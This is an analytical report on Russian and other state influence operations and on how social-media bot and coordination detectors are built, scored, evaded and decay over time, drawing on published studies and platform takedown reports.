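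X suspended many of the accounts. By 10 October, within three days of the first wave, only about 38,000 of an estimated 150,000 quote-posts were still visible, so X had removed about three quarters of them. The operators may not have lost much, since 1,000 X accounts cost about €13 at the 2025 average price. Alethea found little engagement from real users, which suggests the campaign may also have achieved little.

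The October posts also show that one platform's view can mislead. In late May 2026, after its pause and its campaign in Hungary, Doppelganger resumed its usual targeting of France and Germany on Meta's apps but no longer targeted Israel. Five months later, it was targeting Israel's election on X, along with the US midterms and France's 2027 presidential race.

Abandoned tactics also returned on Meta's own apps. Meta removed a small SDA network of 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts whose ads again led to outside sites, using the kind of redirects and country filters that Meta had reported in 2023 and 2024. The operators had evidently kept the ability to run such ads while posting mostly images without links on Facebook.

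### What the leaked files add

Leaked files from SDA help explain why the operators continued despite such poor results. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian outlet The Insider, describes hacked correspondence between SDA and the Russian Presidential Administration, which oversaw the work. SDA kept a folder for the Administration titled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". It contained posts by American politicians repeating a false story about yachts bought for President Zelensky, and articles debunking it.

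A contractor that can present a debunking as proof of its impact has less reason to avoid exposure. Meta suspected something similar in 2024, writing that Doppelganger seemed to have gained far more from its notoriety than from deceiving anyone. Still, the folder shows only what SDA took credit for, and a contractor has reason to exaggerate. Lyndell concludes that the team has had more failures than successes. BayLfV found that some of the staff constantly monitored their click counts, so they also cared about readers.

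Other files describe a possible change of method. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, reviewed 73 SDA documents dating from May 2023 to April 2026. A plan called Project 2026 proposed Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence search engines and AI chatbots. This would make the operation less dependent on social media accounts, and therefore on the platforms that remove them.

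The documents are proposals and don't show how much of the plan SDA carried out. In 2024 search engines generally did not index the clones, but in October 2026 Alethea found fabricated articles from the new clones in Google's index. This change is consistent with the plan, but the operators may simply have been careless.

### Failed enforcement or a weaker operation?

The main argument that enforcement has failed is that Doppelganger has lasted so long. Four years after its exposure, it still clones some of the same newspapers. It replaced seized websites within a day, and its output peaked after two rounds of sanctions and about 20 months of blocking by Meta. Meta has noted that most of the networks it disrupted in 2024 ran their own websites, probably to withstand removal by any one company. By then, Meta had published more than 6,000 Doppelganger domains for others to block.

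Good evidence supports Meta's claim that pressure lowers the quality of the campaigns, at least for the main Doppelganger campaign on Meta's own apps. In 2022 and 2023, readers could click through to a convincing copy of a newspaper's website. By late 2024, any readers the campaign still reached were more likely to see a crude image with no link. The changes in tactics match what Meta was blocking. When it blocked the fake sites' addresses, the operators turned to redirects, and as it filtered text and images, they produced ads that people could hardly read.

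However, some of the poor quality, such as forgotten links, was not a response to filters. The people in charge also had doubts before anyone exposed the operation. Gambashidze's notes from a July 2022 meeting record Sergei Kiriyenko, the senior Kremlin official who directed the operation, saying "it's an impossible task". The FBI agent who wrote the affidavit took this to refer to the difficulty of the campaign.

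There is less evidence that enforcement made the operation expensive. The operators had to buy more accounts and domains, but these are cheap, and nobody has published SDA's spending per reader before and after a countermeasure. BayLfV's server records could help, because they contain clicks for individual campaigns. If clicks per Facebook campaign fell after April 2024 while clicks per X campaign held steady, that would be good evidence that Meta's blocking reduced the return on each article. BayLfV's published report doesn't make that comparison.

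Even a large increase in cost might not stop a state. Franklin and colleagues called Doppelganger a "smash-and-grab" effort that spent heavily despite losing assets every day, which they considered normal for a wartime government campaign. Such a government may accept losses that would put a seller of fake likes out of business, especially if its contractor can report press coverage as success.

The newer campaigns are the main difficulty for Meta's argument. ANO Dialog's network aimed at Armenia had about 9,600 followers on its Pages and about 10,400 on its Instagram accounts, whereas the main Doppelganger campaign built no audience. The Armenia network's AI-generated videos also matched its personas' profile photos, which Meta says would once have taken considerable manual work. If enforcement pushed the operators toward campaigns like this one, it improved their newer methods while making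 their old one worse. Meta caught this network too but doesn't report how long it had been running.

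## How quickly trained bot classifiers lose accuracy

Meta kept changing the filters that Doppelganger's operators had to get past, whereas most academic classifiers are not updated after publication, which makes their loss of accuracy easier to measure. Several studies report large drops, but the causes are often unclear.

### How researchers build and score a classifier

Researchers start with accounts already labelled as fake or genuine. They describe each account by features such as its age, its number of followers, how often it posts and which words it uses. A learning algorithm then searches for combinations of features that separate the two groups. A random forest, for example, builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and takes a majority vote. The trained classifier gives each new account a score, and the researchers choose the threshold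 above which an account counts as fake. They test the classifier on labelled accounts held back from training. In cross-validation, they repeat the training and testing several times, holding back a different part of the accounts each time.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are fake, and the classifier flags 80 accounts, of which 60 are fake. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, is 60/80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of fake accounts that it flags, is 60/100, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

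F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common fake accounts are. In the example, the classifier wrongly flagged 20 of the 900 genuine accounts. At the same error rates, in a set of 10,000 accounts with 100 fakes, it would flag 60 fake accounts and 220 genuine ones. Precision would drop to 21% and F1 to 0.32, although neither the classifier nor the fake accounts had changed. Many papers therefore also report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the share of fake accounts. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random fake account a higher score than a random genuine one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

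### Why a score can fall

Let S(t, u) be the score of a classifier trained on accounts from time t and tested on accounts from time u. Its detector decay after k months is then

D(k) = S(t, t) − S(t, t + k).

A trained bot classifier may lose accuracy because operators change their accounts to get past detectors. Accounts may also change for unrelated reasons, such as a client wanting a new topic or a platform dropping a feature. Published scores can also suggest a decline where there was none, because the training examples never resembled the accounts the classifier later faced. In that case, it would have done just as badly on those accounts on the day it was finished.

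*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) shows how hard it is to separate the causes of lost accuracy. Its classifier had an AUC of 0.95 on the data it was built from, a collection of bots caught with bait accounts, and 0.85 on a more recent sample. Some of that drop came from a harder test, because the researchers had chosen the recent sample to cover the full range of classifier scores, including accounts that the classifier found hard to place. After retraining on both sets together, the AUC was 0.94. This suggests that fresh examples restored most of the lost accuracy, though the figure covers the older, easier accounts as well as the new ones.

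Botometer, originally called BotOrNot, is a public bot detector from Indiana University. *A Network Topology Approach to Bot Classification* (2018) compares its claimed accuracy of 95% in April 2016 with the 48% that other researchers measured on a new dataset a year and a half later. The paper raises the possibility that bot makers learned to avoid a well-publicized tool. Flipping a coin would give 50%, so evasion alone is unlikely to explain the result. The two groups of researchers may have counted different kinds of accounts as bots.

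*LOBO* (2018) tested a classifier on unfamiliar kinds of bots without comparing earlier and later data. Trained on more than 200,000 data points covering many kinds of bots, the classifier was over 97% accurate on kinds it had seen. The study then left one kind out of the training data, tested the classifier on it, and repeated this with other kinds. The classifier did not generalize well to the missing kinds. The bots were already in the archive, so their operators could not have reacted to the classifier. A researcher who encountered one of these kinds a year later might well have attributed the poor result to bots evolving.

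In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic doubt about the high starting scores. On most of the public Twitter bot datasets they examined, decision trees with only a few questions did nearly as well as the best complex models. This can happen when a dataset's bots come from one spam campaign and its humans from somewhere else, because a trivial difference then separates them. Schutzman told MIT Sloan that researchers often collect data for a narrow purpose and others then reuse it uncritically for general bot detection.

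Other bot researchers objected in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023), accusing Hays and colleagues of factual and methodological errors and of misrepresenting earlier work. Even if those complaints are right, *LOBO* had found the same failure to generalize five years earlier. Adding more data of the same sort may not help. Kai-Cheng Yang, Varol and colleagues got better results on unseen datasets by training on a carefully chosen part of their data than by training on all of it (*Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, 2019).

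### Spambots that older tools missed

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that detectors become less effective as bots change. During Rome's 2014 mayoral election, a marketing firm working for one candidate ran almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. The accounts used stolen photos and invented biographies, had thousands of followers, and on most days posted a few quotations or songs. Whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted him within minutes. The paper also covers two groups of advertising bots with similarly convincing profiles, including a group that promoted products on Amazon.

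In one study, 247 Twitter users judged a mixture of accounts, with at least three people looking at each. They recognized 91% of traditional spambots but only 24% of the newer, more convincing ones. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because participants first had to pass a test made up largely of easily recognized spambots and genuine users. Even so, their skill at spotting traditional spambots carried over poorly to the newer ones.

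The detection software BotOrNot caught 21% of the Rome accounts and 95% of the Amazon ones. A classifier that Chao Yang and colleagues published in 2013 to detect spambots that change over time caught 17% and 41%, respectively. Methods that compare accounts with one another did much better because they could detect the Rome accounts' shared retweeting.

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes three waves of bots: crude ones until about 2011, a second wave with fuller profiles and more connections, and a third from 2016 that closely imitates people. By his account, Chao Yang's classifier worked on the second wave but failed on the third, which suggests it stayed useful for a few years. Cresci calls the example anecdotal.

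The 2017 paper shows that detectors can miss bots with an unfamiliar design, but it can't be used to measure how long the detectors took to become outdated. Crude and convincing bots existed at the same time, so "newer" describes the convincing bots' design more than their age. The Amazon accounts were created in 2011 on average and the Rome accounts in 2012, while one group of traditional spambots, 99% of which Twitter had suspended, dated from 2014.

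Cresci writes that platforms removed 60% of older bots and only 5% of newer ones, but much of that gap comes from fake followers that the researchers had bought, which are among the easiest accounts to detect. They made up 93% of the suspended older accounts in the 2017 data. Without them, Twitter had suspended about 17% of the older bots and about 4% of the newer ones.

### Training on one month and testing on the next

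A proper test of decay needs dated accounts from a single campaign. Alizadeh, Buntain, Shapiro and Tucker ran one in *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (2020). They used posts from Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns aimed at Americans on Twitter, and from the Russian campaign on Reddit. The total was about 8,000 accounts and 7.2 million posts, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020). They compared these with random samples of ordinary and politically engaged American users.

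The researchers trained a new classifier for each month, using only publicly visible features of the posts, such as their timing, length and relation to other posts from the same period. In one of the five tasks, the classifier learned from one month's posts and then looked for the campaign's posts in the next. Their article, *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, counts 463 experiments in all. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) reports that the classifiers' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across campaigns and platforms. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for trolls (here, accounts that people run for an influence operation) and the F1 for ordinary users. Venezuela's campaign was the easiest to detect and Russia's was the hardest.

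The classifiers could still track a campaign fairly easily one month ahead, but their results worsened as the interval grew. The researchers took this as proof that the campaigns evolve. That is probably part of the explanation, but ordinary users also change what they talk about. A classifier trained to tell trolls from Americans discussing a primary election may struggle once those Americans move on to other topics, even if the trolls carry on as before. Testing old troll posts against new posts from ordinary users would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from changes in what ordinary users post.

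Princeton SPIA notes that the method works only if someone has already identified recent activity to learn from. Delays in detection therefore add to the loss of accuracy. If investigators take three months to find a campaign, a classifier retrained on it starts with examples that are three months old.

*Still Out There* (2019) offers some evidence of slower decay. It trained a model on known Russian trolls and applied it to accounts still active on Twitter. Human evaluators judged about 70% of the flagged accounts to be very likely Russian trolls. If the evaluators were right, trolls that Twitter had missed still resembled the ones it had removed. But the paper acknowledges that perhaps only the Internet Research Agency knows the truth, and a count of flagged accounts can't measure how many trolls had changed enough to escape the model.

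### Older methods on later campaigns

Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media*, tested a 2019 method that identifies trolls by their language. The method was developed on Russian accounts from the 2016 US election. It did very well on those accounts but less well on more recent campaigns from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, Venezuela and Ecuador. Luceri and colleagues conclude that established methods become less effective against new campaigns.

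However, they trained the method separately for each campaign, on its earlier tweets, and tested it on its later ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show a single trained classifier losing accuracy over time. It suggests that a way of choosing features that worked well for one campaign worked less well for others. The later campaigns also had different operators, targets and languages.

Averaged across the four campaigns, the language method classified users with 89% precision and 97% recall, but its AUC was only 0.68. A classifier that found operators' accounts that reliably would have an AUC above 0.9, so the precision and recall probably describe how well the method recognized ordinary users, who made up most of each dataset. A language model given only each user's hashtags, links and mentions had an AUC of 0.91.

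*Who Let The Trolls Out?* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018) tracks Russian and Iranian trolls through some 10 million posts and helps show why a feature might lose its value. The Russian accounts posted overwhelmingly in Russian at first, and English caught up only in 2016. Their German tweets peaked in late 2017, around Germany's federal election. The Iranian accounts wrote mainly in French from mid-2014 to the end of 2015, then turned sharply toward Arabic after Iran and Saudi Arabia broke off relations. That diplomatic break might have made a classifier trained on the French posts much less useful within weeks.

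Some changes were outside the operators' control. The Russian accounts at first posted almost entirely through a program called twitterfeed, which would have been an excellent clue, but it disappeared from the data when the service closed in October 2016. Zannettou and colleagues conclude that such inconsistency makes automated detection difficult, though they did not run a classifier to measure how much the changes would have reduced its accuracy.

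### Behavior and the Korean comments

An account's pattern of actions may last longer than its wording and topics, which can change with the news. Schneider and colleagues tested this idea on Reddit, using 99 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency and about 12,000 ordinary ones. They recorded each account's activity as a series of steps, each consisting of what had just happened (such as whether anyone had replied) and what the account did next (such as starting a thread, commenting or waiting). They then estimated each account's "policy", the probability of each action in each situation, and trained classifiers on the policies.

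The best of these classifiers reached a macro-F1 of 0.949, compared with 0.912 for one based on post text. Given only an account's first three actions, the best classifier scored 0.914 and the text-based one 0.742. The trolls tended to start by opening several new threads, while newcomers usually started by replying to someone.

The researchers also corrupted the data to imitate noise and evasion. Replacing 40% of the actions with random ones lowered the simplest policy method's score from 0.944 to 0.909. They then simulated hijacked accounts by starting each history with a genuine user's activity. When that activity made up a tenth of the history, behavior-based detection scored 0.901 and text-based detection scored 0.881. When it made up half, the two scored the same.

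These results show that behavior can be very informative, but they don't establish how long it remains so. Schneider and colleagues divided the accounts at random, so the training and test accounts came from the same campaign and the same years, 2015 to 2018. Random changes are also a mild form of evasion, since an operator who knew the classifier would change the actions that mattered most. Three of the 99 accounts consistently passed as ordinary users, mainly because they started few threads and replied a lot. They may have been cover profiles, or Reddit may have listed them by mistake.

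Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-National Information Attacks*, studied 112 million comments posted on South Korea's main news portal from 2006 to 2025. They trained a classifier on 70 accounts that a Korean security institute had identified as foreign trolls in 2024 and 81 users whom three researchers agreed were not trolls. The classifier had an F1 of 0.94 in cross-validation. They then applied it to about four million users and flagged 23,998. Harsh condemnation of South Korea was the most common theme in the flagged accounts' troll comments throughout the period, far ahead of praise for the neighboring country suspected of running the accounts.

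The method favors the apparent finding that this tactic lasted almost two decades. The classifier searches for users who resemble accounts known in 2024, and it treats condemning Korea as one sign of trolling. It would probably miss an operation that took a different approach in 2010.

The number of flagged accounts is also uncertain. The classifier flagged 0.59% of users, and wrongly flagging 0.59% of ordinary users would alone produce about 24,000 suspects. The test included only 81 ordinary users, far too few to detect such an error rate. Some of the suspects are probably trolls, because their monthly activity followed that of the known trolls more closely than other users' activity did (a correlation of 0.85 against 0.70). Kim and colleagues describe the suspects as predictions, not confirmed state actors.

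### Does cost explain which features last?

Facebook's engineers argued in 2011 that a detector lasts longer if it relies on things that are expensive for the attacker to change. The studies of bots partly support this. Having few followers was once a sign of a bot, but later bots had plenty, and Cresci reports that 1,000 fake followers can cost as little as $12. The Rome accounts could copy a real person's profile for almost nothing, but they had to keep retweeting the candidate because his campaign had paid for that. The Reddit trolls faced a similar constraint. Half of them started new threads in about 85% of their actions, presumably because a thread gets more attention than a reply, so acting like ordinary users would have reduced their audience.

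But a feature that is easy to change can last for years if the operator has no reason to change it, as Spamouflage's habits did. In the Korean study, following known trolls and repeating one's own comments were among the most useful signs, and an operator could easily stop doing either. And twitterfeed stopped being a clue because a company closed, regardless of how hard it would have been for the trolls to switch. The effort and expense involved probably determine how hard a feature is to change, while the operator's incentives and knowledge determine whether anyone tries. None of these studies estimates how hard each feature is to change and compares that with how long the feature remained useful, so the engineers' argument is plausible but untested.

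Archived data also leave out the operator's knowledge of the classifier. A Russian troll who posted in 2016 could not respond to a classifier that researchers trained in 2020. The month-by-month results therefore describe how fast a classifier loses accuracy when nobody is trying to defeat that specific classifier. Operators who know about a classifier can make it outdated much faster. Automation services got below Instagram's threshold for follows within a day of the first blocks, and an accurate classifier trained on the previous week's activity could have become nearly useless in that time. Archives, like takedown reports, also leave out the operators nobody caught.

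A platform could separate ordinary decay from evasion by running two classifiers that start out equally accurate but use different features. It would act on the flags from one and only record the flags from the other. Changes in topic and technology would make both less accurate, but operators would have a reason to evade only the one that got their accounts removed. If the active classifier lost accuracy faster, and did so again after the two swapped roles, the difference would measure deliberate evasion.

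## How coordination is detected, and how operators loosen it

Accounts that look ordinary individually can still be exposed by what they do together, as the Rome bots were by retweeting the same candidate. Cresci reports that from about 2012, several research teams independently began to compare accounts with one another instead of judging each alone. One account changing its username is unremarkable, but in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) found 23 accounts that had taken the same username within five days.

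Classifiers for single accounts can still do well when there are enough labelled examples. *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks* (Smith, Kao and colleagues, 2020) reports a classifier with 96% precision and 79% recall on accounts from known operations. But some of the genuine examples were mainstream media accounts, which are probably easier to tell from trolls than ordinary partisans are. Group methods need no labelled examples, so they can find an operation unlike any seen before.

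Cresci names two errors that group detection methods could still make in 2020: missing small groups that coordinate loosely, and flagging real people who coordinate closely of their own accord. If an operator loosens coordination and the defender responds with a more sensitive detector, more real people get flagged.

### From shared posts to suspicious groups

Pacheco and colleagues set out the standard method. The researcher first chooses a trace, a kind of action that independent people would rarely have in common, such as sharing the same links, reposting the same posts, using the same hashtags in the same order, or posting at the same moments. In a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organization in Syria, they chose reposts. They dropped accounts with fewer than ten reposts because a few matches can easily be coincidence.

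Each remaining account becomes a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every post that anyone in the data reposted. The entry is zero if the account never reposted it. Popular posts get a lower weight, under a scheme called TF-IDF, since it is hardly suspicious that two people repeated the same celebrity. The researcher then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of accounts:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

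Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 0 for accounts with nothing in common and 1 for accounts with identical habits. Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts by similarity, kept the strongest 0.5% of links, and treated each set of connected accounts as a group. The groups they highlight include one that reposted support for the White Helmets and another that reposted attacks on them.

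The last step is to inspect the groups and compare them with ordinary users, because the method finds coordination whether or not anyone is being deceived. In tweets from 22 October 2018, about two weeks before the US midterm elections, the largest group consisted of 404 accounts that had all posted calls for gun control through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted on its users' behalf. People who let an app tweet for a cause from their accounts are coordinated, but they aren't necessarily hiding who they are.

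### What dilution costs the operator

Suppose two accounts each share four links, and three of those links appear in both accounts. If every link has equal weight, a · b is 3 and each vector has length √4 = 2, so the similarity is 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75. Now suppose each account adds four links that the other does not share. a · b is still 3, but each length is now √8, so the similarity falls to 3/8, or 0.375.

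The operator had to double the number of posts to halve the similarity, so half of what followers see from each account is now unrelated to the campaign. Software can easily produce the extra posts, so the attention they draw away from the campaign may be the larger drawback, but none of the studies in this section measured it.

TF-IDF makes dilution less effective when the added links are popular. If the original links each have a weight of 3 and the added ones a weight of 1, the similarity falls only to 27/40, or 0.675.

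Operators could also dilute one kind of action with another. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* that a detector that merges all actions into one network might miss coordinated hashtags among thousands of random likes and follows, so they keep a separate network for each kind of action. This protects against likes that hide hashtags, but not against links that hide other links, as in the example above. They present dilution as a threat to plan for and do not report an operator who used it.

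### What a lower threshold costs everyone else

Lowering the threshold enough to catch the diluted pair, whose similarity is 0.375, would also catch two campaign volunteers who each share four links, two of them in common. The volunteers' similarity is 0.5.

The number of ordinary pairs makes this worse. Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss an election and 100 of them belong to an operation. The operation's accounts form 4,950 pairs, and the other accounts form about 49 million. If one ordinary pair in a million passes the threshold, the network contains about 49 false links, which a researcher can check by hand. If a lower threshold lets through one in 10,000, the network contains about 4,900 false links, nearly as many as the operation's 4,950 possible links.

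Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested thresholds on Twitter accounts from known state operations. They began with strict cut-offs from earlier work, including Nizzoli and colleagues' study of the 2019 UK election. The average AUC was between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the trace, so the detectors did little better than chance at best. Tuning the cut-offs to the known account labels raised this to between 0.52 and 0.72. For shared links, the best cut-off kept the top 20% of similarities instead of the top 0.5%. A defender facing a new operation has no such labels, so even these modest scores are optimistic.

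Ranking accounts by eigenvector centrality worked better than filtering links by strength, raising precision by 0.42 on average at similar recall. An account's eigenvector centrality is high when it resembles many accounts that are themselves well connected. This ranking should also make dilution less useful, because an account can stand out through many weak resemblances even if it closely matches no other account. However, large fan communities can also produce many weak resemblances.

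### Tests on known operations

No single trace worked for every operation. The table gives the share of each operation's accounts that appeared in the similarity networks Luceri and colleagues built. An account missing from a network cannot be detected through it, so these figures are upper limits on recall.

| Operation | Rapid reposts | Same reposts | Same links | Same hashtags | Similar text | All five combined |
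|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12% | 58% | 77% | 17% | 32% | 84% |
| Cuba | 71% | 94% | 44% | 82% | 73% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 11% | 76% | 89% | 70% | 81% | 96% |
| Iran | 22% | 62% | 61% | 25% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 34% | 59% | 94% | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 61% | 85% | 91% | 38% | 77% | 96% |

The combined network gave an average AUC of 0.83 without any labelled examples. A classifier trained on the combined network for all the countries together had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70.

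The data probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. Twitter had released every tweet from the operations' accounts, whereas Luceri and colleagues had at most 100 tweets from each ordinary user. The Chinese data had about 2,700 tweets per operation account and 46 per ordinary account, and an account with more tweets has more chances to match another.

Missing campaigns in Twitter's lists of removed accounts can also make scores too low or too high. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) points out that a method gets marked down for finding a real campaign that Twitter missed, because the campaign counts as a false alarm. Scores can be too high because the operations that hid best never got onto the lists.

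Later tests on 26 labelled operations produced more modest results. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) estimate how likely two independent accounts would be to act so close together in time. The estimate depends on a null model, which describes how independent accounts would behave. For example, one null model lets each account keep its usual hours, and another allows for everyone reacting at once to a viral post. Their best combination of trace and null model had a median F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods. Over all traces, the median under the best null model was 0.40, even though they gave the method the number of accounts to look for.

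*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) combines reposts, hashtags and links, and reports a best average AUC of about 0.75. The method did well on operations from Cuba and Venezuela, but its performance varied widely on the rest.

Iannucci and colleagues also found that a dense cluster is poor evidence of an operation. Under one null model, the signal in ten of the networks was too weak for any reliable detection. Their search still found a significantly dense cluster in all ten, but only one of those clusters matched the operation better than a random selection. Comparison with ordinary users can also change larger conclusions. The 2023 Twitter study reported possible signs of collaboration between states, but according to Iannucci and colleagues, Pantè and co-authors later found no statistical evidence of this once they included ordinary accounts.

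### How group size affects detection

Iannucci and colleagues also calculated how strong coordination must be for a detector to notice it. They give each pair of accounts a score of −ln(p) − 1, where p is the probability that independent accounts would act at least as closely together. The average score is 0 for independent accounts. For a group of k accounts among n, practical methods work when the group's average score exceeds the smaller of

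√n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)).

With 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs an average score of about 1.0, or a typical p of 0.13. A group of 50 needs 2.0, or a p of about 0.05, and a group of 25 needs 4.2, or a p of about 0.006. So members of a small group have to act together much more conspicuously before a detector can find them. The formula assumes a single uniform group and independent pairs, and real operations don't meet those assumptions.

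In theory, a defender can make up for this by combining traces. Four equally informative and independent traces would halve the required score. In the 26 operations the gain was smaller, partly because a typical pair of accounts could be tested on only one or two of the seven traces, having too little in common on the others.

### Elections, several platforms and video

Researchers who study a current election have no list of the coordinated accounts, so they can estimate precision by inspecting the accounts they flag but cannot measure recall. Most therefore set very strict thresholds.

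*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) looked for shared links on X, Facebook and Telegram in May and June 2024. Links suit this purpose because they are the same on every platform, whereas the wording of posts varies with each platform's format. The study found accounts on Telegram and X systematically promoting Russian-affiliated media. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (Minici, Cinus and colleagues, 2024) found a dense group within a network of about 2,000 accounts. The researchers inspected the group's posts and profiles and traced an operation that promoted the Republican presidential candidate across X, YouTube and other websites.

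An operator who divides the work between platforms can still leave a trail, provided that researchers can see both ends of it.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 793,000 videos about the US election from August and September 2024. In August, 68 accounts used identical sequences of hashtags. Their usernames all began with the same candidate's name, their videos had the same watermark, and they posted within five minutes of one another. Another group promoted one website and grew from 16 accounts to 33 between August and September.

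Several other traces failed to identify coordination on TikTok. Video transcripts were similar because many people reuse the same clips of speeches and news. A cluster of users who replied to the same people were committed partisans who showed no sign of shared timing or content. Some groups that were coordinated had little to do with politics, including one that sold merchandise to supporters of both parties.

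TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the suspicious accounts. Operators who lose so few accounts have little reason to give up matching usernames and hashtags.

### Have operators loosened coordination in response?

The TikTok study describes several possible attempts at evasion. One group in September used a shorter, reordered version of the August accounts' hashtags. Other accounts placed political clips beside unrelated footage, such as chocolate-making, or used a variety of synthetic voices. But the study does not connect any of these to the launch of a detector, and some may have served to hold viewers' attention. Its thresholds also keep only the most similar accounts, so a group can drop out of the results without changing its behavior. Luceri and colleagues caution that new campaigns in September obscured the August patterns in this way.

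In *Amplification to Synthesis*, Cho and Yoon (2026) report a larger change. They compared tweets from several hours around a presidential debate in 2016 with posts from a similar period in 2024. Within groups of posts on the same subject, the average overlap in wording fell from 0.99 to 0.27, and the share of reposts fell from 40% to almost zero. They consider this consistent with operators using AI to write varied posts. But the comparison can't show that any operator changed, because the 2016 data came from a known Russian operation and the 2024 data from general election discussion. Ordinary people write varied posts without AI, and much of the identical wording in 2016 came from reposts.

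Other evidence suggests that coordination remained recognizable for years. The 2023 study by Luceri and colleagues trained a model on accounts active up to a given year and used it to identify accounts that joined operations later. With a 2017 cutoff, the model had nearly perfect precision and an F1 above 0.70, although many of the accounts it had to find became active only in 2018 and 2019. If operators had thoroughly changed how they coordinated, the model should have failed. But Twitter may have found the later accounts because they resembled earlier ones.

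The 2026 results from Iannucci and colleagues are open to the same objection. The crudest null models, which treat nearly every coincidence in timing as suspicious, worked best. Iannucci and colleagues infer that the known operations were not hiding by matching the normal timing of ordinary users' activity, but add that operations that did so may be missing from the data.

The revived "Enemies of the People" campaign comes closest to a dated example of operators adapting to a detector. Its new accounts hid their connection to the site within two months of its exposure. But the change also followed account suspensions, and nobody has shown that a similarity detector prompted it.

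None of the group-detection studies described here shows how long after a detector was deployed operators began deleting posts, staggering their timing or working in smaller cells. To measure that delay, a platform would have to record when it began acting on a trace of coordination and follow the same operator through a second signal that it kept secret, as Instagram did with automation services. Without that record, researchers can't distinguish an operation that learned to loosen its coordination from one that was loosely coordinated from the start.

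### Group detection with less data

Outside researchers built these methods on unusually extensive data. Twitter released more than 140 datasets covering operations from 21 countries, and its academic search service provided data on ordinary users for comparison. By contrast, Linvill had only X's screenshots and an archive when he studied the Chinese network that X announced in August 2026.

Other sources have closed or are incomplete. Cinus and colleagues collected Facebook posts through CrowdTangle, which was defunct by the time they published, and gathered posts from X through its website. Luceri and colleagues could not study reposts on TikTok, partly because its research interface gave limited access to them. Researchers may also never see posts that were deleted before they collected their data.

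Missing data harms group detection more than it harms the study of single accounts. A researcher who sees a random half of all posts will see both posts in only about a quarter of matching pairs. If two accounts each share 400 links, 300 of them in common, the half sample will contain about 200 links from each, with about 75 in common, so their similarity will fall from 0.75 to 0.375. This is the same loss of signal that the operator in the earlier example caused by doubling the number of posts.

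Schneider and colleagues cite restricted access as one reason to study the order of a single account's public actions, which requires no information about the account's connections. This avoids the problem of missing pairs but gives up evidence that is visible only across a group of accounts.

The shortage of new data also limits what researchers can learn about adaptation. The operation accounts in the 2023 Twitter study date from 2010 to 2020, and Iannucci and colleagues call for new test data with more varied forms of coordination. If operators have loosened their coordination since 2020, researchers can't tell from a detector's score on those accounts.

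## What simulated contests between bots and detectors show

Researchers who lack recent examples of evasion can create their own. In a simulated contest, a program changes the behavior or posts of artificial bots to make them look more human or harder to detect. In some versions, the detector then retrains on the new bots, and the program changes them again. Unlike archived accounts, simulated ones can react to the detector. Defenders can also use the contests to look for weaknesses in a detector before an operator finds them.

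### Evolution, reinforcement learning and text

Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, used a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection, to evolve bots that behaved more like genuine users. They wrote each account's history as a string of letters, one for each tweet, reply or retweet. Over 20,000 generations, the algorithm altered and recombined the strings of artificial accounts, keeping the versions whose shared patterns came closest to those of 3,474 genuine users. A detector that examines such strings had an F1 score of 0.923 on ordinary spambots but 0.298 on the evolved ones. A second detector, built on a different principle, did slightly better on the evolved bots (0.480) than on the ordinary ones (0.435).

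The algorithm searched for bots that behaved like humans, without testing them against a detector. It used the same kind of similarity measure as the first detector, so it is unsurprising that the first detector failed and the other did not. The evolved bots also had a new weakness, because their actions were almost completely unpredictable, whereas people tend to favor certain actions. A check for excessive irregularity could expose them.

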